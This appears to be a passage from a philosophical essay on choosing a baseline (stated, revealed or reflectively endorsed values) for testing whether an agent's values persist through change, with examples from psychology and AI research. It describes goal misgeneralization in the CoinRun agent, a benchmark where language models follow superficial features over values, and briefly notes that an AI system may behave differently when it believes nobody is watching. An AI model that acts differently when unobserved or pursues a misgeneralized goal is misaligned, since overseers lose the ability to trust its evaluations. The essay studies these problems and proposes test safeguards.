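Defenders of revealed values can accept most of this and reply that the mistake is inferring too much from too few choices. On their view, a claim about someone's real preferences has to predict what the person would do in other circumstances as well as the present ones. So if Daniel now values money more than his children, he would work Saturdays even if his job were safe, his daughter didn't need braces and none of his colleagues came in. If he would stay home in all of these cases, his Saturdays at work showed that he was under pressure, and the inference about his values was wrong.

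His revealed values are then the whole pattern of what he would choose given different costs, beliefs and expectations about other people. The choices his sister has seen are a small sample of that pattern. To test persistence, she should compare the patterns before and after the change under matching conditions. This is why the tester in the helping example had to bring the cost back down to 2.

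The pattern in someone's choices can include tastes that vary with circumstances. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. A tester who compared this person's choices on a Friday and a Saturday would think their tastes had changed, while one who compared two Saturdays would not.

A pattern of this kind can be made to fit any series of choices if the options are described in enough detail. Beck discusses Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next because they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. To fit both choices into one unchanging ordering, an economist has to describe the options as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". By the same method, Daniel would always have preferred "Saturdays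 with the children before taking a commission job and Saturdays at work afterwards", and no evidence could show that his values had not persisted.

Testers can avoid this by deciding how to describe the options before the shift, and by keeping the description simple. The helping example meets this standard. It represents the person's values with a single number, which an observer can use to predict what the person will do however much they must give up to help. The observer can therefore find out if the number is wrong.

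*Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024) offers a related defence, arguing that preferences in the behavioural sense can sometimes explain what people do. One condition is that nobody can separate the agent's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour. That may be enough to explain a purchase, but a test of persistence has to separate the two, because it is meant to show what stayed the same in the agent when the environment changed.

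### The coin and the wall

Even a long and perfectly consistent record of choices can fit more than one value. AI researchers demonstrated this in 2022 with *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Plaut credits the first demonstrations to Langosco and colleagues and to Shah and colleagues, and describes one that used the simple video game CoinRun.

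The player in CoinRun has to reach a coin by jumping over walls and gaps and avoiding enemies. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, jumping over the gaps and avoiding the enemies as skilfully as before.

The agent was trained on levels with the coin on the right, and it had apparently learned to go right. A tester who had recorded its value before the change as "get the coin" would conclude that the value hadn't persisted, while one who had recorded "reach the right-hand wall" would conclude that it had. The training record fits both descriptions equally well, and another thousand levels like these wouldn't have helped, so the tester needed to move the coin before settling on a baseline.

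Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built the same ambiguity into a test of language models. They tested what a model infers about a user's values from the user's choices, so the model is in the tester's position. In one of their examples, an assistant sees someone repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain treatments and who all happen to work in family medicine. The assistant might learn that this person wants clear explanations, or it might just keep recommending family doctors.

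In the benchmark, each model reads up to 40 choices that an imaginary user made between two AI products. The user's choices always tie a moral value to a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer a product that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then predicts the user's choice when the pairings are swapped, so that one product avoids harm informally and the other promotes justice formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the feature, and random guessing gives 0.5.

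Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 11 moral values, using scenarios from eight areas such as healthcare and finance. The average score was 0.30, meaning the models followed the superficial feature 70% of the time.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| All nine models, standard prompt | 0.30 |
| Highest-scoring model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.40 |
| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.23 |
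| Models reason step by step first | 0.25 |
| Prompt tells models to follow the deeper value | 0.33 |
| User's preferred value is tradition | 0.51 |
| User's preferred value is universalism | 0.42 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same families. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. One would expect this, because if formal language and avoiding harm always go together in the examples, adding more of them doesn't show which one the user cares about.

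The user's choices fit both answers, so a model that scores low isn't exactly wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction based on the value isn't always the reasonable one, and that such a perfect overlap is a worst case. The models also had to pick one of the two products, with no option to say they couldn't tell. Better models have since replaced all nine, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

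The scores show which way the models leaned when the evidence left the question open. Instructing them to follow the deeper value barely helped, but they did well in separate checks where the researchers named the values involved. Ashkinaze and colleagues take this to mean that the hard part was working out the value from the choices. People also checked the materials. When they were told which value a user preferred, they correctly predicted the user's choice in 91% of trials, but this doesn't show how well they would have inferred the value from the choices.

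A tester can fix this by separating the attributes before the shift, either by moving the coin or offering harmless products in both formal and informal language. This only works for attributes the tester has thought of and can vary. In Plaut's paperclip example, supervision is the hardest attribute to vary because observing a choice is a form of supervision. The tester would have to record what the system does when it believes nobody is watching, and then find out whether it really believed that.

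## The case for values endorsed on reflection

Suppose Daniel has been working Saturdays to pay for his daughter's braces, then discovers that his insurance would have covered them. He regrets every weekend he missed. If he had also been telling people that money had to come first for now, his words would have misled them about his values, as his choices did, because he didn't know about the coverage. Daniel himself would say that he got it wrong both times. Reflectively endorsed values are an attractive baseline because the tester corrects his words and choices only by standards that he accepts.

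*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simpler example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. A tester could account for Fred's beliefs, as in the example of the stranger who needs help.

People can know the relevant facts and still make a mistake, in the sense that they would disown their choice on reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano who knows the money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. He would give it if he imagined those lives vividly enough. Another man, trapped by a boulder, can't face cutting off his own hand to escape, though he would want himself to do it if he could think about it calmly.

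### The unwilling addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. These are *first-order desires*, meaning desires to do something. He also wants the desire to stay off the drug to be the one that moves him to act, which Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. This is more than wanting to have a desire. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand patients better, without wanting the craving to lead to drug use.

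Frankfurt contrasted the unwilling addict with a "wanton" addict, who may feel the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. When the craving prevails, the unwilling addict can say that it moved him against his will, but the wanton addict can't, because he had no view about what should move him.

Frankfurt drew his distinction to explain free will and personhood, but it is also useful in a test of persistence. Suppose the unwilling addict takes heroin every day in both January and June, but by June he is glad to be an addict. His attitude to his choices has reversed even though he still makes the same ones. If instead he gets treatment and stops, but hates the addiction as much as ever, his second-order volition persists through the change in his choices.

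Second-order desires may not always deserve priority. A gay man who grew up in a church that condemned homosexuality may wish he could lose desires that he is later glad he kept. A footnote in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Michael Smith, who argued that theories basing reasons on desires give no grounds for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. People can also have third-order desires about their second-order ones, and so on. Asking people which desires they endorse is therefore not enough, and several philosophers have tried to specify when an endorsement should count.

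### Ideal conditions and ideal advisers

Lewis (1999) argues in *Dispositional theories of value* that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, which is close to Frankfurt's idea, and the ideal condition is imagining the thing as fully as possible. To find out whether he values a life of long hours and high pay, Daniel would have to imagine living it, including the evenings. Lewis admits that the theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been valuable if we had been differently disposed. This is awkward for a theory of value but less of a problem for a tester, because a change in an agent's dispositions is exactly what the test should detect.

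On the philosopher Peter Railton's account, a person's good is what an adviser would want that person to want. The adviser is a version of the same person who is fully and vividly informed and makes no errors of reasoning. The adviser may want different things for the actual person than for himself. A fully informed Daniel would have no use for a course on household budgeting, but he might well want the real Daniel to take one.

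In Smith's version (2009), to judge something desirable in certain circumstances is to believe that you would want it in those circumstances if you were beyond all rational criticism. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith argues that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. He draws on a list of things that can break the link between judgment and motive, including tiredness, illness, apathy and despair. So a depressed father who stops playing with his children may still judge it desirable to play with them, and someone who watched only his choices would wrongly conclude that he had stopped caring.

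Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, goes further than any of these. He designed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, which would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. For example, another week of thought would show Fred a much easier way to get what he wants.

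Yudkowsky explains the clause about the people we wish we were by imagining that Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred wants on reflection. The clause about growing up together brings in the influence of other people, because nobody's values develop in isolation. Fred also has a say in which of his desires the process should take into account.

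The parts of the proposal that deal with disagreement between people matter less to someone testing a single agent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, describes people who know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments and have better self-control. It recommends the idea only for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

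### Asking and predicting

The simplest way to find out what an agent endorses is to ask after it has had time to think. The tester can then observe how the answer differs from the one before deliberation, what reasons the agent gives, and whether the answer is the same a week later. The pop-up window in the kidney study and Anthropic's question to its models about the constitution both worked this way. Endorsement found this way is called *actual endorsement*. Deliberation gives people a better chance of answering well, but their answer is still a stated value and has the same weaknesses as any other.

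*Hypothetical endorsement* is what the agent would accept after reflection that hasn't happened. Nobody can observe it, so the tester has to predict it. Daniel's sister might predict that he would give up Saturdays if he knew about the insurance. She can check this by telling him, but she can't check what he would say if he knew everything relevant to how he should live. Sobel mentions a common objection to theories of this kind, which is that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want.

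Errors in prediction also add up. The tester has to predict both E0 and E1, and if each prediction can be up to e away from the true profile, the estimated distance between E0 and E1 can be wrong by as much as 2e. For example, if each prediction can be three places off, an apparent change of five places could be no change.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures that could help a tester decide how far to trust a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the outcome is. *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts themselves, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need a lot of education and argument before agreeing with one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.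 Spread is a particular problem for tests of persistence. Daniel may reach one conclusion in February and another in October without any change in his values, if he could easily have reached either one in February.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith had leaned towards the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after idealization, *because* they would value it. He came to doubt that the theory could supply an authoritative standard. His argument goes roughly like this:

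1. People have no stored list of values that anyone could simply read.
2. The idealization procedure therefore has to settle what a person values, because there is no finished answer for it to uncover.
3. Some procedures plainly don't count, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head.
4. The procedures that do count must owe their status to something independent of the person's attitudes, to the person's actual attitudes, or to the attitudes that the person would have once idealized.
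5. None of these picks out a single authoritative procedure.

Carlsmith explains the first two premises by comparing people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the instruction "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its code. Engineers could make Clippy smarter and then check the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. But they wouldn't need idealization, because they could just read the slot. Human values are tangled up with beliefs, habits and moods, so a tester who wants to know whether a procedure has preserved Daniel's values can compare the result only with his words and choices, which the procedure was supposed to correct.

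Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, since a person who knew everything would have nothing left to learn from the world. But no human brain could hold all that information. Carlsmith imagines "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something that Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says this something is a bit like happiness and probably isn't conscious.

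In Carlsmith's thought experiment, Joe can create either a world full of happy puppies or the world favored by Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a vastly enlarged mind. Joe leans towards the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be an enormous mistake. Joe knows he would agree if his own mind were enlarged in the same way, but this doesn't tell him whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become alien to him. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding to have their dog put down should consult a similarly enlarged version of the dog. If not, it is unclear why Joe should defer to Galaxy Joe.

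Full information may also fail to determine which values a person would endorse. Reading a certain novel before a certain experience, rather than after it, may lead someone to different values. Facts alone don't settle how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. The tester could add requirements such as empathy, consistency or calm, but would then have to explain why, for example, people judge better when calm. Carlsmith thinks any such explanation brings in a value judgement.

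Relying on the person's actual attitudes about how to reflect would avoid imposing the tester's judgement. Daniel, for example, might want to decide after a week away, with his bank statements in front of him. However, people can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and Daniel's choice of method might depend on the weather or on what he has just been reading. This option also gives his views about reflection authority over all his other values, and it is hard to say why they should have it. He might even choose a bad method, as some people would by picking one that protected their present beliefs from any further evidence. If their actual attitudes are the standard, nobody can call this a mistake.

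Rejecting this method on the grounds that people wouldn't choose it if they were idealized is circular, because nobody has yet said how to idealize them. Requiring people to approve of the procedure afterwards is too weak, since a skilled brainwasher could produce a paperclip maximizer who remembers the brainwashing as discovering the truth. Adding further checks doesn't help much either. If ten copies of Joe spend a thousand years making sure that each step is sound, someone can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't take a billion years.

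Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless the person chooses to grant it. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject this self, even if every procedure led to it.

The argument is less of a problem for a test of persistence than for a theory of value, because the tester can choose one procedure, use it before and after the change, and report the result as specific to that procedure. Suppose Daniel reached the same ranking in February and October, each time after a week away with his bank statements. That would be a real finding, but it would be wrong to report it as the survival of his true values, because another procedure might have given a different result.

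### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question, which Sobel sets out before replying, about why we should idealize someone's desires at all. Enoch compares this with servicing a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have this reason to service it. People who think that desires make things good for a person likewise seem to have no reason to improve the desires first, unless they secretly believe in a right answer that better desires would track.

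Philosophers who define a person's good by her desires could use her actual desires rather than idealized ones, but they would then have to accept some implausible results. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and she would be miserable. Idealized desires give more sensible verdicts. Enoch replies that many different theories could match our verdicts, so this alone is no reason to believe any of them. Others point out that people really do try to imagine their options more fully before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps falsely, that some things are valuable whatever anyone wants. He concedes that his argument does not rule out the position of philosophers who openly propose to revise how we think about value.

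Sobel replies that idealizing is meant to give people an accurate understanding of their options. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it even though they would love it. An experimenter carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best would have them clean their palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure that toothpaste didn't spoil the first taste. These precautions make sense even if there is no fact about which flavour is best beyond what this person likes. Enoch maintained his objection in a reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

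Sobel's reply seems right, but it justifies less idealization than many philosophers want. It supports giving people information and experience, but not deleting a desire because its owner is ashamed of it or forcing conflicting values into a consistent ranking, since neither is needed to find out what pineapple tastes like. A tester who wants to leave Fred's hatred of Steve out of the profile needs some other reason, such as Fred's own wish to be rid of it.

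### When reflection changes the values

Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it. Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say she had learned a better way to live from it.

Suppose she reads the novel in May. If the tester's idealization procedure includes reading it, then she would have endorsed egoism on reflection even before she read it, and her endorsed values have persisted through what looks like a complete conversion. If the procedure leaves the novel out, she may well fail the test, even though her words and choices are the same in both cases. A language model that rewrites its own instructions after deliberating raises the same problem, because the tester has to decide whether the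 deliberation was part of the measurement or part of the change.

Measuring actual endorsement also requires the agent to reflect, which can change the values the tester measures later. If Daniel's sister talks him through his priorities in February, he may start the sales job with firmer views about weekends than he would otherwise have had. Her test in October would then partly measure the effect of that conversation.

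A tester can estimate the size of this effect in a group of people. Suppose 200 people are about to start sales jobs, and a randomly chosen half spend a day in February deliberating about their priorities. Afterwards, they rate the importance of family at 7 out of 10 on average. In October, all 200 people deliberate. Those who also deliberated in February give family an average of 6, while those deliberating for the first time give it a 5.

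| Group | February, after deliberating | October, after deliberating |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberated both times | 7 | 6 |
| Deliberated only in October | not measured | 5 |

A tester who followed only the first group would report a fall of 1 point. Because the tester chose the groups at random, the second group would probably also have averaged about 7 in February, so the fall without the February session was about 2 points. The session seems to have halved the fall. A real study would also need people who had not changed jobs, to account for other things that happen between February and October.

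This design gives a group average and can't show what Daniel would have been like without his sister's questions. This is easier with a language model, because a tester can run the deliberation on one copy and leave another untouched.

Random assignment doesn't show whether a day of deliberation uncovers what people already cared about or gives them new values. The altruist who read the novel couldn't settle this about herself either, because her answer depended on whether she had read it yet.

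### Judgement in unfamiliar conditions

Machine learning systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the CoinRun agent did, and when given *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to make them go wrong. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argues that human values probably have both weaknesses. Dai once thought people had the equivalent of software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested a worse problem, that people may judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and often judge badly outside it.

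One objection is that a person's values can't be wrong, because they are the standard for what is right. Dai answers that people's responses to unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and it would be strange to treat random responses as anyone's real values. Another objection is that humans can reason explicitly, notice when something is odd and distrust their first reaction. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in.

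Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but notes that both can be wrong in the same direction, or one can be confident enough to override the other. Cults and conspiracy theories already take hold this way. Dai expects the check to work much less well against something far better than humans at finding persuasive but false arguments.

Dai offers an analogy and some examples but doesn't measure how often people's reflection fails. Even so, the worry applies directly to tests of persistence, because a distribution shift puts people in unfamiliar conditions, where they may reflect badly just when the tester asks for their considered view. Long idealization makes this worse by taking them still further from anything they know. Ordinary Joe, for example, has no experience to help him judge a world of light and mirrors.

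A partial remedy is to have people reflect away from the new conditions. Daniel could spend a week away from the sales office in October before answering, just as the tester in the helping example returned the inconvenience to its old level. If he then gave the same ranking as in February, the office had probably affected his judgement more than his values. This won't work if the new conditions are permanent, or if someone has already persuaded him with a bad argument that he would still believe while away.

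### More modest procedures

One way to avoid Galaxy Joe is to idealize much less. Yudkowsky recommends this between friends. He says people should act on a guess about what a friend would want only if the friend would readily agree, and shouldn't act on it if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. Carlsmith similarly trusts an imaginary "ghost" of himself, which can travel anywhere and see the effects of his actions but isn't much smarter than he is. When he imagines the ghost building a civilization of advisers, who modify themselves and become increasingly hard to understand, he starts to lose confidence in them.

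A tester can actually carry out a modest procedure, but it misses errors that take longer to correct. Fred would probably need years to outgrow his hatred of Steve, so a week of reflection might leave his plan in place. For AI, Yudkowsky proposes giving distant predictions more weight as warnings than as instructions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. A tester could likewise use a long-range prediction as a reason to recheck a result, without including the prediction in the profile.

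Testers can also use several procedures and rely only on the results that all of them produce. Daniel might consider the same arguments in two different orders, once alone and once with his sister. If his ranking moves by four places between two suitable procedures in the same week, a three-place move between February and October is no evidence of change. If he ranks his children above money under every procedure and only the middle of his list varies, the tester can check whether he still ranks his children above money later and leave the rest open. Carlsmith accepts something like this. He thinks his possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but that none of the remotely plausible ones would devote his resources to eating bricks.

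The evidential value of agreement among procedures depends on how varied the procedures are. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an idea could be so seductive that it wins over every version of him on the way to full information. All the procedures would then agree, but he could not infer from their agreement whether the idea deserved to be accepted. Yudkowsky leaves open whether different starting procedures would converge or reach different conclusions, each of which would seem right by its own standards.

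The agent could also choose the procedure before the change. Daniel could decide in February that he will trust whatever he concludes after a week away in October, with his bank statements and without his colleagues. The sales job might still shape his answer, but it could not shape the test. This option also rules out the brainwasher, whose methods win approval only afterwards. But it relies on Daniel's actual attitudes in February, so Carlsmith's objections to relying on actual attitudes apply. Daniel might choose badly, or he might learn in October that the procedure would make him give up something he loves, and reasonably reject it. Whether his February choice should still bind him depends on which self has authority, which is disputed. The tester can at least ask him in October whether he still accepts the procedure, and record his answer separately from the ranking.

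## The case against privileging any one baseline

Anyone who argues for stated, revealed or endorsed values as the baseline assumes that Daniel already has values and that one kind of evidence reflects them most accurately. A critic could say that he has no settled ranking of family and money until somebody asks for one. Another could say that his values are whatever best explains his words, choices and reflection together. A third could leave open whether he has values and what they consist of, and say that the right baseline depends on what the test is for.

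### Preferences made on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about pairs of bets like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

One bet is safe and the other is a long shot, but on average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Someone who prefers the safe bet should choose it and also ask more to sell it. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite mismatch, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and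 83% of the students never showed it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the reversals is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later matched their choices.

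The pattern also appeared when 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one who had chosen a near-certain 400 points all three times over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Going by his final answers, he would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each round. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how such a loop would lose them points. The other two refused to change their answers, insisting that they showed how they really felt.

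That student always chose the safe bet but always priced the long shot higher, so he would pass a retest on either question. Real winnings depended on both answers, so both count as revealed values. A tester who trusts choices over words would still have two rankings for him and no obvious reason to prefer one.

*The Construction of Preference* describes a repeat of the experiment, run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, people chose each about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, the figure was 87%, so knowing someone's choice hardly helped predict which bet they would price higher. Slovic concludes that for complex or unfamiliar options, people have no "master list" of preferences to consult and instead construct an answer when they need one.

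The same thing happens with more serious matters than bets. Given two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. To test whether people's trade-off between lives and money had persisted, you would first have to specify whether you meant the one shown by their choices or the one implied by the figures they filled in.

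On this view, people may have no ranking before the test that could persist through the change. A tester can still check whether people answer the same question the same way before and after the change, but whether they do depends on the question as well as the person.

The main objection is that people don't construct their preferences from nothing every time. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. A first-time parent may not know whether a heavy stroller is good because it is steady or bad because it is hard to push, but a parent who has owned one does. In their first experiment, 84 students chose between annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Preferences stabilized fastest among students who had first faced real trade-offs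 between the noises. Economists also eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Daniel has been a father for years, so he is hardly making up his concern for his children when his sister asks about it. But he has never worked on commission before, so he may give settled answers in February and improvised ones in October, and a tester could mistake the improvising for a change in values.

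Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money, and inferred the bet's value to each person from those choices. Most preference reversals disappeared with this method, but they were common again when the same people named a value directly. People were fairly orderly within each kind of task, which counts against the idea that they make up their answers at random, but the two tasks still gave conflicting results.

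People can also have stable values without a stable ranking of their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people first evaluate their options by several standards, then weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. Someone facing the two bets may steadily value both a good chance of winning and a big prize, and improvise only how to weigh them. Daniel may likewise care about his children and about money in both February and October without ever having had a fixed rate of exchange between them. The evidence on reversals is therefore a good reason to doubt that fine-grained rankings persist, but only a weak reason to doubt that any values persist.

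### The best explanation of all the evidence

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought that what someone believes and wants depends on how we can best make sense of them. Davidson argued that we can't interpret people unless we take most of their beliefs to be true and to fit together, which is his principle of charity. Dennett proposed treating a person, an animal or a machine as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting its behaviour from that. In his view, if the predictions are reliably good, it really has those beliefs and desires.

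Neither was writing about tests of persistence, but their approach suggests how to handle conflicting evidence. For example, Daniel might tell his sister in October that the children come first, work most Saturdays anyway, and regret it when he learns that the insurance would have paid for the braces. One explanation is that he now cares most about money. That fits the Saturdays, but we would have to dismiss what he says as habit and his regret as an act. The other is that he puts the children first and thought they needed the money. This explanation is better because it fits his words, his work and his regret, even though the Saturdays alone might have suggested the first. If he had shrugged at the news and kept working, the first explanation would look better.

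Charity does more work here than it may seem. AI researchers often model imperfect choosers with the formula

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is how much the person values it, and β is how reliably they act on their values. At β = 0 they choose at random. If you reverse the sign of both β and U, their product stays the same and so does every predicted choice. A father who loves his children and usually acts on it is therefore indistinguishable, by his choices, from one who hates them and usually acts against his own wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second father either. An interpreter has to assume that people are at least roughly rational.

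Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a less demanding version of this assumption, that people make sensible use of their limited time and attention. Choices made after longer thought then count for more as evidence of their values. A Saturday shift that Daniel accepted after considering it for a week would tell us more about his values than one he accepted in ten seconds on the phone.

Dennett accepted that when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. A person may also have no complete ranking of their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, adding $100 to one should settle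 the choice. If the person is still torn, their ranking is incomplete, and a tester who sees them choose to stay in January and leave in June shouldn't report that their ranking has changed.

Critics worry that a generous enough interpreter will never report a change in values. Such an interpreter can explain Daniel's Saturday work first by his children's braces, then by his boss, and later by his being tired and not thinking straight, and conclude each time that his children still come first. Testers have the same problem if they describe options in enough detail to fit any series of choices.

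Defenders can reply that a good explanation has to predict, and that every added excuse makes it less probable. Daniel's sister might start out thinking that the braces and a new love of money are equally likely explanations. She might also think he has a 90% chance of stopping once he has paid for the braces if they are the reason, but only a 10% chance if the reason is money. If he pays the bill and carries on, the odds become nine to one in favour of money. She can suggest that he has another bill to pay, but unless she has evidence of one, this won't make it much more likely that he is doing it for the children.

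A tester can apply the same discipline to persistence. She fits one set of values to the evidence from both moments, allowing for changes in Daniel's circumstances and beliefs, then fits a separate set to each moment. Two sets will always fit at least as well as one, so she has to set a tolerance beforehand for how much better they must fit before she reports a change.

### What the test is for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be judged by the norms of their role. In support, they point out that people who rate chatbots' answers during training are usually judging something narrower than what they want overall, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. A tester could similarly choose the baseline that suits the job when checking whether values persisted.

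A bank deciding whether to keep trusting an employee with clients' accounts wants to predict harm. Her sincere belief in her own honesty matters only as far as it helps predict what she will do, so the bank should look mainly at her choices, ideally when stealing would be easy. A doctor whose patient once refused a treatment should respect the patient's autonomy. That means asking what the patient wants now that he understands the options, and not overruling him because his eating habits suggest he wants to live longer than he admits.

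Choices are a poor guide to welfare because, as Beshears and colleagues describe, what people choose can differ from their actual interests. It is less clear what should replace them. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches discusses Joe, who can afford either cake or fruit in a cafeteria. Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, so the philosopher Daniel Hausman says that he truly prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues object that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He takes the cake when he sees it and regrets it when he looks in the mirror, and they see no reason to assume that he reasons better at the mirror.

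DesRoches considers the fruit the better choice for Joe if he has a stable commitment to his health, approves of that commitment on reflection and has a plan for eating accordingly. DesRoches treats choices that fit the plan as evidence that Joe is better off, without claiming that they constitute his welfare. Knowing that the test is about welfare is therefore enough to rule out some baselines, but not to choose a single one.

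Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. All four can change, and Kanwal and Tran say it is unclear which should have authority when they conflict. One of their examples, which could describe Daniel, is someone who earns money to support a family but whose extra work then undermines that commitment.

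Kanwal and Tran propose separate limits on how AI systems change people, to address worries such as conflict between layers, later regret and excessive influence. To measure influence, they compare a person's preferences with those the person would have developed under some alternative, such as minimal intervention by the system or, in education, a human tutor. The baseline is therefore neither the earlier self nor the later one. They also add up the gap over time, so a one-point gap lasting ten weeks counts as much as a five-point gap lasting two. They leave the alternative and the size of each limit open, because choosing them involves value judgements as well as facts.

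### Fixing the baseline in advance

This freedom is also the main objection to letting a test's purpose determine the baseline. If a company's AI system describes itself as it did before but behaves differently, the company could claim afterwards that the test was always meant to measure self-description.

Even if researchers don't change a test's purpose to suit the result, choosing among results makes errors more likely. Suppose that tests on stated, revealed and endorsed values each have a 10% chance of missing a real change, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one test misses the change is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so running all three and publishing only the most reassuring result nearly triples the error rate.

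The obvious remedy is to write down the purpose, baseline, exact questions and tolerance before collecting results, much as medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial. This also helps with the other two views. If preferences depend on the question, the tester at least asks the same question both times. An interpreter who has said in advance what would count as a change can't explain it away so easily.

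A developer who knows from earlier models that self-descriptions rarely change can register them as the baseline and be fairly sure of a pass. One protection is to give the people who would suffer from a mistake a say in the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue similarly that everyone with a stake in an AI system should help to agree its standards. Another protection is to report the results on all three baselines, whichever one the tester registered. A reader worried about harm can then look at the system's choices even if the developer was more interested in how it describes itself.

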